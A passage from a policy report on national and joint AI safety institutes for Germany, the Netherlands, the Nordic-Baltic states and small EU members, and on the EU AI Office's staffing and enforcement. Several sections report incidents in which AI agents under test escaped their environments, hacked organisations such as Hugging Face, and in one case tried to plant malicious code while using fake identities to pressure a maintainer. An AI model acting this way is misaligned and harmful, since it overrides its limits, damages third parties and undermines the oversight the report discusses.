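Such a team cannot resolve a dispute over an unreleased model or a confidential result, because somebody has to test the model again, and only a body with the developer's consent and secure computing can do that. As of late October 2026, Germany's BSI was in contact with Anthropic about Mythos but had run no tests of its own on it, according to *Bundesregierung*, the technology blog mobiFlip's summary of government answers to parliamentary questions.

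British experience suggests that ministers will use an expert body once they have one. Bitkom reports that other departments now regularly ask AISI for advice and support. However, Bitkom wants Germany to copy AISI, and the requests don't show that the departments needed a body of 250 people to answer them.

A foreign institute's priorities can also change. Wählisch notes that when the Trump administration renamed the American institute in 2025, it shifted the institute's mission toward national security, innovation and American competitiveness. A European minister might therefore want a second opinion on its findings. A German government could redirect a German institute just as easily. To reduce this risk, Wählisch recommends stable funding, open research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient results.

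Testing also carries risks that reading other people's reports doesn't. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) took unauthorised actions on the live internet while AISI was testing them. Wählisch describes how one agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and wasn't actively monitoring them. It discovered the incident itself and disclosed it. A new institute in a small country could make the same mistake as this well-funded team of specialists, and constant monitoring takes staff.

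### The German decision

Kira sent its proposal to the Chancellery and several ministries in March 2025. The National Security Council, which Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs, adopted the decision on 8 June 2026, more than two years after Germany had promised in Seoul to support such institutes. According to the Rhein-Zeitung, the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said the institute would have world-class experts who could quickly test new models such as Mythos and advise the government on them. He named the British institute as a model.

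The government chose to start with a virtual institution that draws on people and structures in two existing agencies, the BSI and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA). BNetzA is now the central German authority for enforcing the AI Act. By early August this initial unit was at work and in contact with its French and British counterparts and the AI Office, according to Pralle and colleagues.

On 31 August Germany's interior and digital ministries announced the launch of a national AI safety institute in Berlin, AISI Deutschland, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*. The institute is to assess the opportunities and risks of AI models for Germany, advise the federal government, work with European and transatlantic partners on common standards, and share security findings with businesses and civil society.

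The BSI has said that the institute won't do regulatory or market surveillance work, but both agencies behind it have enforcement powers. Pralle and colleagues think the institute's connection to these agencies could make developers reluctant to share confidential information.

The ministries reportedly chose Berlin for the institute's first phase because it is close to the federal government. The Saarland had offered to pay the rent for a time if the institute came to Saarbrücken, Bavaria had campaigned for Munich, and individual members of parliament had favoured Dresden and Darmstadt. Pralle and colleagues would keep the institute in Berlin after the first phase, because much of its work will be urgent advice to ministries and meetings that may involve secret material. That seems right for a body whose main job is to advise ministers, though a laboratory that mostly published research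 could work as well in Saarbrücken, beside the research institutes there.

### A narrow or a broad mandate

Germany has an institute but hasn't settled what it should study. The table compares the main positions.

| Source of the position | Subjects | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Council, June 2026 | Mainly the effect of advanced models on Germany's cybersecurity | The government intends to widen the remit in a second phase |
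| Initial unit, August 2026 | Cybersecurity at the BSI, unintended faults at the BNetzA | The border between the two is not always clear |
| Bitkom | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, mass manipulation | No labour, consumer or data protection, and no AI ethics |
| Researchers at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence | Also privacy, ethics, human oversight, and AI in employment, healthcare, public services and law enforcement | None mentioned in Wählisch's summary |

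Bitkom argues for a narrow mandate because other bodies already deal with workers' rights, consumer protection and privacy, and because an institute that keeps to its core tasks can better resist political pressure and protect its technical reputation. According to Wählisch, the DFKI researchers want an institute that also examines how AI affects people's work, health and dealings with the state.

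The national-security argument supports Bitkom's version. Software that unfairly rejects job applicants is harmful but doesn't threaten the state, and the AI Act already requires each country to employ people who can inspect it. An institute covering eight subjects would also need more kinds of experts than one covering four.

Bitkom's subjects are largely those that AISI already covers, whereas foreign institutes have little reason to study how AI works in German hospitals or police stations. A narrow institute therefore risks duplicating work done abroad, and a broad one that of regulators at home. Germany is large enough to accept some duplication of foreign work in return for its own view of the most serious dangers. A smaller country may do better to have its few experts study local questions, whether or not they work in an institute.

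The present division of labour doesn't quite match either proposal. The news agency dpa-AFX illustrates the BNetzA's share of the work with two product faults, a self-driving car that recognises an obstacle too late and a medical program that overlooks a tumour. Loss of control over AI and AI help with making biological weapons, which AISI and Bitkom both treat as central, don't fit easily into either agency's share. dpa-AFX also points out that the two shares overlap, and refers to the American models that broke into real companies' systems during tests, which was both an unintended fault and a cyberattack.

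Pralle and colleagues warn against an unclear remit, because developers want to know whether they are dealing with a scientific partner or a future regulator. At least one developer, OpenAI, says it supports a German institute and offers its experience from abroad in *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), a lobby-register entry from August. This support makes some cooperation more likely, but it is weak evidence of the institute's value to the public, since a company can easily welcome a body that has no power over it.

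### Money and legal form

Bitkom wants at least €100 million for the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that. It would release the money in stages, and only as the institute recruits excellent staff. This sensibly guards against the institute having a large budget and nobody qualified to spend it. Pralle and colleagues also mention a proposal for €60 million.

The government has adopted neither figure. In late October it told parliament that it had no concrete plans yet for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding, and that it would build the institute up step by step, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026). The 2027 federal budget doesn't show how much the government intends to spend on AI or how it will divide the money, according to the news article *Bund verschleiert KI-Ausgaben*. mobiFlip does report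 a framework contract worth up to €250 million to buy secure AI platform services.

The legal form is also undecided. Bitkom, Kira, and Pralle and colleagues all favour a GmbH (limited company) owned solely by the federal government. Kira takes SPRIND, the federal agency that funds high-risk inventions, as its model, and Pralle and colleagues also point to it. The government would appoint the director, could give instructions and would have full rights to information. SPRIND can carry 30 per cent of its annual federal allocation into later years, which would suit an institute whose test priorities may change within months. However, Pralle and colleagues stress that this freedom comes from a special law, not from the company form, and they leave open whether an ordinary public body could have it too.

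On 13 November 2026 the Bundestag debated a motion by the Greens to turn the institute into a capable and independent testing body, and referred it to committee, according to its *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026). The motion also asks for more staff, money and equipment for the BSI, so the Greens evidently don't regard a stronger cybersecurity agency as a substitute for an institute.

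Germany's decision is evidence that a large state wants a national institute, but it doesn't yet show other governments what such an institute can achieve. Wählisch proposes useful measures of success, such as whether an evaluation led a company to change a model or helped an authority prevent an incident. The German body has existed for only a few months, with borrowed staff, and can't be expected to have such results yet.

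### Sweden and its neighbours

Sweden's AI Commission, an advisory body, proposed an institute for AI security in November 2024, about four months before Kira wrote to the German ministries. The Swedish government's AI strategy followed in February 2026.

The proposal does not appear to have led to an institute by September 2026. Sweden is not on Wählisch's list from that month, which covers comparable bodies in ten countries and the European Union, or on Bitkom's June list of nine countries. The Swedish government hasn't necessarily rejected the idea, since Germany also took two years to act on the promise it made in Seoul.

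If Sweden, with about 10.6 million people, spent as much per person on an institute as Britain does, the institute would have roughly £10 million a year, more than the American institute's budget. That would pay for serious work on one or two risks. Sweden is probably the Nordic country that could most easily justify the expense.

Denmark, Norway, Finland, Ireland and Switzerland are also missing from both lists. Judging by its joint letter with Estonia, Finland would prefer the work to be done at EU level rather than nationally.

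The point about the Union market applies most fully to Switzerland. Harm in an EU country is at least harm to part of the Union, but a danger that affected only Swiss banks or hospitals would fall outside the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Switzerland also can't ask the AI Office to act on its behalf. It therefore has a stronger case than Ireland or Denmark for having its own experts, though this doesn't reduce the cost of an institute.

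### A state a tenth of Germany's size

Parts of the case for a national institute don't depend on population. A state of 8.4 million people, a tenth of Germany's population and slightly less than Switzerland's, is as responsible for its own security as Germany is. Its ministers need advisers with security clearance just as much, and they find foreign test reports just as hard to judge.

If this state spent as much per person as Bitkom proposes for Germany, it would have a budget of €5 million a year for the first two years and €7.5 million a year after that. AISI spends about €300,000 a year per employee, including computing and other costs, based on Bitkom's figures for its budget and staff. At that rate, €7.5 million would support about 25 people, perhaps ten of them technical specialists. Each of Bitkom's four subjects would have two or three specialists, and one resignation could stop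 the work on biological weapons.

At the same rate, a unit of six people would cost less than €2 million a year. Its staff could read foreign evaluations critically, repeat published tests, add a few tasks based on local software and brief ministers on classified matters. They couldn't independently evaluate every new frontier model, but a minister in a country of 8.4 million people would seldom need them to. The minister would often need someone to explain British findings and their consequences for the country's own power grid.

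Germany also started with two sizeable agencies it could borrow staff from. A smaller state has fewer specialists in its cybersecurity office, and moving six of them to AI would leave more of the office's other work undone. Even for a modest unit, the state would have to hire at least some new people.

The first phase of the German plan is still a useful example for such a state. The initial unit needed no building or special law and was in contact with foreign institutes within about two months of the decision. A smaller government could set up a similar unit inside its cybersecurity agency and decide later whether the work needed more than that. If ministers repeatedly asked questions that the unit couldn't answer without testing unreleased models, that would be a good reason to go further.

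## The case for a joint or specialised institute

Few small states can afford an institute like Britain's, but they need not leave all testing to others. A government can set up a joint institute that it founds, funds and governs with other states, or a national body that studies a single risk. It can also form a coordinating unit from people who already work for its cybersecurity agency, research institutes and regulators, as France has done.

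A joint institute makes most sense for neighbouring countries that don't have an institute yet. The Dutch prime minister, however, would like to build one with three countries that already have their own. A national speciality is worth having if the state can already draw on the right experts, and a famous company in a related industry doesn't guarantee that it can. A coordinating unit is the cheapest option and the quickest to set up, but its members can easily neglect it.

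### Sharing an institute

The five Nordic and three Baltic states have about 34 million inhabitants. If they founded a joint institute and matched British spending per person, it would have £33 million a year, half of AISI's budget. That would pay for about 50 technical specialists, enough to cover several risks, while Estonia alone could afford two.

The founding agreement would have to settle who pays. The table compares two ways of dividing the £33 million.

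| Country | Population | Equal shares | Shares by population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 10.6 million | £4.1m | £10.2m |
| Denmark | 6.0 million | £4.1m | £5.8m |
| Finland | 5.6 million | £4.1m | £5.4m |
| Norway | 5.6 million | £4.1m | £5.4m |
| Lithuania | 2.9 million | £4.1m | £2.8m |
| Latvia | 1.9 million | £4.1m | £1.8m |
| Estonia | 1.4 million | £4.1m | £1.3m |
| Iceland | 0.4 million | £4.1m | £0.4m |

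If the eight states split the budget equally, Iceland would pay about £10 per person. Shares based on population are fairer, but Sweden would then pay nearly a third of the budget and might expect a similar share of influence. As a compromise, a council could give each state one vote on the yearly programme but require the largest contributors' consent for changes to the budget. A scientific director should choose the individual tests, because eight governments can't negotiate over every new model.

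European governments already share expensive technical bodies. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, founded in 1975, runs a global weather model that few of its members could afford alone. Members contribute according to national income, and their national weather services use the model's output to make local forecasts. A joint AI institute could work similarly, with shared staff running the expensive tests and a few people in each capital adding questions about local software and explaining the results to ministers. The United Kingdom remained a member of the weather centre after Brexit because the centre isn't an EU body. A joint AI institute outside the EU's structures could also include the UK, Norway or Switzerland.

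Unlike weather forecasts, some of an AI institute's work would be secret. Intelligence services usually share information on condition that the recipient doesn't pass it on without permission. If Norway learned that a hostile state was probing a type of grid controller, it might tell Sweden and Denmark but not all seven partners. The institute would therefore need a common area for results that every member may read, and closed projects for material from one or two of them. Members would have to accept each other's security clearances. They should also agree in advance whether a government may warn its own grid operators about a dangerous finding before the others have decided what to do.

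Developers might be harder to satisfy. A company that lets AISI test an unreleased model has to trust one government, but with the Nordic-Baltic institute it would have to trust eight. The institute could reassure the company by letting only institute staff handle the model and sending governments just the conclusions, but ministers would then learn less than they might from a national institute.

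A joint institute could fail before it opened, because eight countries could argue for years about where to put it. Even within Germany, cities and states competed to host the national institute. Later, a new government in one member country might withdraw and stop paying its share of the budget. In an emergency, several ministers might need the same ten specialists at once, each for their own country's hospitals. Long funding commitments, a notice period for leaving and a guaranteed share of testing time for each member would reduce these risks, and members should agree on them before the first crisis.

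### The Dutch debate

In a June 2026 policy paper, *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*, Laurens Dassen, leader of the pro-European party Volt, asked the cabinet to create a council of AI experts from science and practice, and to give judges, officials and politicians better access to digital expertise. His proposals didn't include an AI safety institute, but by September he was proposing one as well. On 16 September Henri Bontenbal, the leader of the Christian Democrats (CDA), supported his call to look seriously at new AI rules, according to Nieuws.nl's *Dassen krijgt bij Bontenbal steun voor regels voor AI* (2026).

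The next day the prime minister, Rob Jetten, said he too wanted the Netherlands to have an institute. He would prefer to set it up with countries that already have one, such as France, the United Kingdom and Germany, according to Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland* (2026). Jetten also planned to discuss much tighter AI rules with like-minded countries around the UN General Assembly, without the United States or China.

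Sharing would be cheaper. The four countries have about 240 million inhabitants, 18 million of them Dutch. If they split the £66 million annual cost of an institute by population, the Netherlands would pay about £5 million a year. A Dutch institute funded at the British rate per person would cost £17 million a year and be about a quarter of the size of the shared one.

But Jetten's three preferred partners already have their own institutes and have little reason to help pay for a fourth unless it does something theirs don't. The Netherlands would probably have to join one of those institutes' projects or host a joint laboratory for a single subject. It could offer staff, money or perhaps time on the computers of its planned AI factory in Groningen, meant to serve companies, researchers and public authorities. Germany may be the most promising partner because it hasn't yet settled its institute's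 legal form or long-term funding and could still make room for a second country.

The cabinet was more cautious than Jetten in the AI vision it published on 6 November. According to Rijksoverheid, the Dutch government's website, the cabinet is examining whether to found a Dutch institute that could help recognise and deal with new risks in time. The website's summary of the vision leaves open whether other countries would take part. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* that the institute would be modelled on the British one and that an advisory report is due in December.

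The vision assigns no money to an institute. Its only funding figure is €120 million for Dutch participation in an EU-wide AI project, which the cabinet had already set aside in September, according to Gore-Langton. The money will be available from 2027 and is meant for new technology and infrastructure, according to IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026). The same amount would fund a Dutch institute at the British rate for about six years.

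Dassen called the vision a "toothless tiger" because it came without a budget. For the institute, this criticism is a little early, since the cabinet is still waiting for advice on whether to found one and can reasonably wait to fund it. The criticism will be fair if the cabinet decides to found the institute and still provides no money.

The cabinet can also draw on a 2026 study by TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research. Its four parts cover scenarios for AI safety, the rise of AI safety institutes, a market consultation, and AI safety initiatives in the Netherlands. The last part is the most relevant to the choice of design. If Dutch organisations already have most of the necessary skills, a unit that brings them together may be enough, but if nobody in the country can test a frontier model, the cabinet will have to hire people who can or find a partner that has them.

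The cabinet also wants to work more closely with Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, which it calls "middle powers". All four have a seat in the international network of institutes. A Dutch institute wouldn't automatically get a seat, but it would give these countries' testers a Dutch counterpart to work with, though a small coordinating unit could do that too.

### A unit made from existing agencies

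France founded INESIA in January 2025 by bringing together four existing organisations, without creating a new legal body. The table shows what each contributes and which Dutch bodies could do similar work.

| Member of INESIA | Main expertise | Possible Dutch counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency | Attacks on computer networks and defence against them | National Cyber Security Centre |
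| Inria, a public research institute | Computer science and AI | CWI, the national institute for mathematics and computer science |
| LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory | Measurement and product testing | TNO |
| PEReN, a government centre of data scientists | Technical support for regulators of digital platforms | Digital infrastructure inspectorate (RDI) and data protection authority (AP) |

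The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which reports to the prime minister, steers INESIA together with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise. INESIA studies systemic risks to national security, supports the enforcement of AI rules, and evaluates models' performance and reliability.

INESIA relies mainly on its members' staff and laboratories. This made it cheap to found, but it also makes it hard to see what the members give up. If ANSSI lends INESIA a specialist for a month, that specialist isn't protecting French networks during that time, and the loss doesn't appear in any budget.

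INESIA has so far contributed mostly to testing methods. It took part in the international network's joint testing of AI agents in 2025 and contributed to the network's 2026 guidance. AISI has achieved more with its findings on particular models, such as the weaknesses in GPT-5. But AISI is more than a year older and has its own staff and a large budget, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether INESIA's structure works.

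A coordinating unit's members all belong to one state, so they can exchange secrets without a treaty, but they still need rules for doing so. A cybersecurity agency can't show everything it knows to researchers whose job is to publish, and developers may be as wary of regulators in the group as they are in Germany. The unit could let one non-regulatory member hold all the developers' material and bar the others from using it in enforcement.

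Some Dutch agencies already work together on AI. In December 2024 the civilian and military intelligence services (AIVD and MIVD) and the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security (NCTV) published a joint analysis of AI threats. They concluded that autonomous AI able to take control over people was not a threat to national security for the time being and was very unlikely to affect it.

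In *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, Nicolaï (2026), a senator for the Party for the Animals, asked ministers whether that judgement still holds after OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and into other organisations' systems. Nicolaï also asked which Dutch and European bodies may investigate and stop an AI system that becomes dangerous without a hostile state or criminal behind it. A coordinating unit could revise the 2024 analysis every few months, but it could stop a dangerous system only if one of its members had the legal power to do so.

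The main danger for a coordinating unit is that every member leaves the work to the others. Dutch supervision under the AI Act shows how responsibility can remain unsettled even in a country with capable agencies. According to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet stap met toezicht op Europese AI-regels* (2026), the cabinet proposed in April 2026 that existing regulators supervise AI in their own fields and that the data protection authority cover areas with no obvious regulator. That authority and the digital infrastructure inspectorate would coordinate the others. The plan is sensible because companies would mostly deal with regulators they already know.

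But Willemijn Aerdts, the state secretary for the digital economy, told parliament that the country was in a "vacuum", according to Security.NL's *Staatssecretaris*. Part of the Act was already in force, but the government hadn't yet designated the regulators to enforce it. This delay doesn't prove that agencies can't share the work, because the cabinet needs a new law to designate regulators, and a coordinating unit without powers wouldn't need one.

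A coordinating unit should have a director who answers for its results, a small budget of its own and a written right to call on its members' staff. If the director can't get two specialists from the cybersecurity agency on the evening a dangerous model comes out, the unit can do little more than pass information between its members. If it met those conditions, the unit would be a good first step for the Netherlands. It could start within months, as Germany's initial unit did, and it would give a foreign partner someone to negotiate with if Jetten still wanted a joint institute later.

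### Choosing one speciality

Ten people who study only AI-assisted cyberattacks will probably do better work than ten people divided among four risks. A specialised national body is also simple to govern, because one ministry funds it and one director runs it.

A state with one speciality still needs information about other risks. It could exchange results with another state. For example, the Netherlands could test hardware while Denmark tested biological risks. Neither government would have to contribute to a common budget, but they would need to agree on what each must share. Otherwise the Netherlands might hand over detailed reports and receive only a public summary in return.

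An exchange also requires a lot of trust. The Danish team might have to withhold the biological details of a test, and Dutch officials without biologists of their own couldn't judge whether its conclusion was sound. If only one team in Europe studied a risk, nobody else could repeat its tests to check the results. At least two states should therefore cover each of the most serious risks.

If new institutes specialise, as Araujo and colleagues suggested, each state could choose a subject that matches its strengths. Countries in the chip supply chain would take on compute governance, which means monitoring and controlling the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Computing power is practical to monitor because training a frontier model takes a very large number of advanced chips, which few companies can make.

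The Netherlands seems an obvious candidate because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print circuits on silicon wafers for the most advanced chips. The Dutch cabinet calls ASML a "unique asset in the global AI stack", according to IO+.

### What ASML adds

ASML's expertise is several steps away from the risks of an AI model. The company sells its machines to manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan, which makes chips designed by companies such as Nvidia. Data centre operators install the chips, and a developer trains a model on them. Being able to position a wafer to within a nanometre doesn't qualify an engineer to judge whether the model can plan a cyberattack. The engineers' knowledge also belongs to ASML, and a Dutch institute would still have to recruit its own experts.

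ASML mainly gives the Dutch state bargaining power. In its international AI strategy, *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie*, the cabinet describes the benefits of the chip industry as economic and diplomatic. The government decides on export licences for ASML's machines, so its officials also learn who can make advanced chips and where. This helps them estimate how much computing power a country could build up, which is useful for compute governance, but they can do this work without an AI safety institute.

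The Netherlands is also unlikely to use this bargaining power to get access to American models. Gore-Langton notes that the country has joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chips, computing power and AI infrastructure. A government that needs American cooperation on chips will be reluctant to threaten the United States over access to models.

More ambitiously, Dassen wants investors, scientists and companies like ASML to discuss building a verification mechanism into AI chips that would show where and how the chips are used. If governments agreed to limit the training of the most powerful models, inspectors could use the mechanism to check that everyone complied.

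ASML couldn't build this mechanism by itself, because its machines print the circuits that its customers ask for. Nvidia or another chip designer would have to include it. Somebody would also have to find out whether a chip's owner could fake its location or switch off the reporting. The Netherlands has researchers who could do that, and their expertise doesn't depend on ASML. A group at VU Amsterdam has found security flaws in Intel's processors. A few people with those skills would give a Dutch institute a speciality that would add to what AISI and the German institute do.

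The international strategy also suggests cybersecurity as a less obvious Dutch speciality. The cabinet describes the Netherlands as internationally recognised in the field, with good information and close cooperation between government and companies. People who investigate attacks on Dutch networks know which steps attackers find difficult, and testers need that knowledge to design realistic tasks for a model.

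Cybersecurity fits the Dutch government's expertise better than chips do, and ministers would probably use the results more often. But Britain and Germany already study AI-assisted cyberattacks, so the Dutch would have to find tasks that others hadn't covered. Research on hardware security would add more to shared knowledge. A small team could begin with attacks on software that Dutch ports and water boards use, and take on chip security if governments start negotiating an agreement that depends on it.

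### Subjects nobody chooses

If states choose subjects that match their industries, they will leave some serious risks unstudied. The Netherlands might take chips, Denmark might take biological risks because of its drug companies, and Switzerland might study AI in banking, but no country has an industry that would lead it to study loss of control of AI systems. Meanwhile, Germany, Estonia and the Netherlands could all make a good case for choosing cybersecurity.

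A small state could specialise in other risks and leave loss of control to Britain's AISI, which covers it. The state would then still rely on Britain for that subject and have little influence over work on the most speculative risk, which is also the hardest for governments to judge.

Governments could instead list the risks, identify those that no competent team covers, and jointly pay for that work. EU countries could do this through the European Artificial Intelligence Board, and a wider group could use the international network. At British costs, ten states paying £500,000 each could fund about eight technical specialists on loss of control. The team could work inside an existing university or institute. It could test models that are already public, which would avoid many of the problems with secrecy and developers' consent.

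Neither the Board nor the network can force a state to take an unpopular subject or keep paying for it, and a new model can make a neglected risk urgent within months. Participating governments should therefore review the division of work every year. A state should be more cautious about choosing a speciality that requires a chip-testing laboratory, because the equipment can't be switched to another subject, while specialists who design and run evaluations can switch fairly quickly.

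## Whether the AI Office and foreign institutes can serve small states

A government that leaves frontier testing to others needs them to have enough staff, examine the risks it cares about and tell it what they find. For the EU's smaller members, the AI Office is the obvious body to rely on, because these states already help to fund it and it has legal powers over developers. Britain's AISI has more staff and more testing experience, but it has no obligations to foreign governments.

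Neither the AI Office nor foreign institutes fully meet a small state's needs. The AI Office has about 40 people to supervise the most capable models, and it appears to have spent its first four months of enforcement asking developers questions without testing their models. Member states can ask it to act but have few rights to see what it learns. AISI's public reports help everyone, but a foreign government can't count on hearing about a dangerous model before its release, when a warning would be most useful.

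### The AI Office's staff and budget

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave these figures to a member of the European Parliament who asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce rules on advanced models. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Commission lists five other units in the office, covering subjects such as robotics and innovation, so most of the 140 don't supervise frontier models.

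Press counts of the safety unit are slightly lower. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put it at 36 people in late July, and tportal at 37. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* cites a researcher's estimate of about 35. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was adding 38 people to the Office, but 38 is probably the size of the whole unit, since it is so close to the other counts.

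The Office has grown steadily. The earliest figures in the table come from *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024), and the second row comes from Transformer.

| When | Whole Office | Staff on the AI Act or frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 on the AI Act as a whole |
| September 2025 | More than 125 | No figure |
| Before August 2026 | More than 140 | More than 40 in the safety unit |
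| Late July 2026 | About 145 | 35 to 37 in the safety unit |

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, complained in 2024 that Britain alone had five times the EU's capacity for overseeing AI. He was comparing AISI's 150 staff with the 30 people who worked on the Act. The gap hasn't narrowed, as AISI now has about 250 staff, roughly six times as many as the AI Office's safety unit. Unlike AISI, the unit also has to enforce the Act.

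Voss wanted the Office's two units for compliance and safety to have more than 200 people by the end of 2025. The think tank Pour Demain later recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Both estimates come from people who want stricter enforcement, and nobody knows exactly how many officials the job takes. But even 160 people would be only about six per member state.

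Funding is harder to compare. In 2025 Transformer used figures from the Center for Future Generations to compare the Office's €46.5 million with the £100 million AISI started with, but the British sum was start-up funding, not an annual budget. The comparison probably understates the Office's disadvantage, because the Office spreads its money over many more tasks (Transformer counted well over 100 responsibilities).

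The Office has struggled to recruit, partly because of pay. The jobs it advertised in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at the leading companies can earn more than $1 million. Hiring takes several months, and some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, and the Office faces informal pressure to balance nationalities. By contrast, AISI hires people of nearly any nationality for many technical posts.

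The safety unit also lacked a permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported that Delescluse would fill the post, but that the Office still had no lead scientific adviser a year after applications closed. Delescluse has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience in telecoms policy, according to tportal, but no experience working directly on AI safety. That matters less for a manager than it would for the scientific adviser, whose job includes evaluating general-purpose models.

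In November 2025 the AI Office planned to hire another 53 people, according to *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Those posts were meant for the work on AI systems that the Digital Omnibus has since moved from national authorities to Brussels, and for a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI systems under supervision. A member state that hopes for closer attention to frontier models therefore can't assume that all 53 will work on them.

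### The first four months of enforcement

Before August 2026 the AI Office could only talk to developers. It held what the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss with a company how it assesses and reduces risks. The Commission still prefers these talks and uses its formal powers only when they aren't enough.

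The Office used those powers within a month, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of questions covered security, independent outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. Virkkunen didn't tell Euractiv which companies had received these questions (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Another set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summaries of their training data.

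The Office faced a harder case after AI agents running on OpenAI models escaped from a test in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had hacked three organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission before the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. No first-wave institute has a legal right to such reports.

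Even so, the Commission didn't get a full picture. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, and Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that it had sometimes learned of incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies don't always know what their agents are doing. The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, which affected the EU and how the companies have changed their safety practices. It has also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

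Four months after the break-in at Hugging Face, the EU AI Office, the only European regulator with power over OpenAI, was still asking which European countries such incidents had affected. This is awkward for a government that relies on the Office, but a national institute in Dublin or Tallinn would probably have known even less, because OpenAI has no duty to report to it. The episode therefore supports strengthening the AI Office more than building an alternative to it.

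The Office may also have limited power over what companies do before they release a model. According to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the Hugging Face case is legally murky because the Act generally exempts testing before release. Virkkunen nonetheless said that companies must report such incidents and that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so. If a company disputed that duty, the Office might have to win a legal argument before it could get answers.

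As of late November, the Commission doesn't appear to have fined any developer or opened a formal evaluation of a model. In an open letter, three think tanks (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) and two members of the European Parliament were still urging EU leaders to follow the requests for information with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. Voss said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

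Four months is a short time to judge by. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's first duties taking effect, but imposed no fines in the first year. Even so, the platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission investigating. But the team enforcing that law was larger and had years of experience in competition cases.

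American pressure could slow the Commission further. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that after the Commission fined Google €890 million under another digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that Washington might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on its commercial interests. A small country would find such pressure much harder to resist alone, which is also partly a reason to leave enforcement to Brussels. But its government should expect the Commission to weigh trade against safety when deciding how hard to press OpenAI.

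### Who runs the tests

Most of what the AI Office knows about frontier models seems to come from their developers. Virkkunen said the Act obliges companies with very capable models to have outside experts test them, and the Office's August questions asked companies how they had done this. An official can learn a lot from the answers, including whether a company tested if its model could help someone make biological weapons. But the company usually picks the outside tester. The open letter points out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check their evaluation results and their use of computing power.

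In July 2025 the Office tried to buy some of that capacity by inviting bids for €9 million of technical help with monitoring general-purpose models, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). It split the work into six contracts, five of them on types of systemic risk such as chemical and biological weapons. One contract covers the safety and security of AI agents, according to the European Commission. Even if the Office spent all €9 million in one year, that would be about an eighth of AISI's annual budget.

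Contractors suit a body that can't pay market salaries or hire outside the EU. They can also serve several governments. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, has worked with both the EU and Britain, according to Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*. But the Office's own staff must still write the contracts, spot weak tests and turn the results into a legal decision. Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, so the Office, AISI and the developers may all want the same people.

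Small states could also rely on the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Anthropic has offered it access to Mythos, according to Pisonero Hernández, and ENISA already advises the Commission department that includes the AI Office. If ENISA accepted the offer, one European team could examine the model for all 27 members. For a small state worried mainly about cyberattacks, an ENISA team with good access might help more than a fine on Anthropic two years later.

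The AI Office can check whether a developer followed its own safety plan and, in a serious case, order changes. It doesn't yet look for weaknesses in models itself, as AISI did with GPT-5.

### What a member state can ask for

The AI Act gives member states several ways to get help from the EU. The table lists the main ones, using the text of Article 75(3) that the EU adopted in 2024.

| Provision | What a member state can get | Limit |
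|---|---|---|
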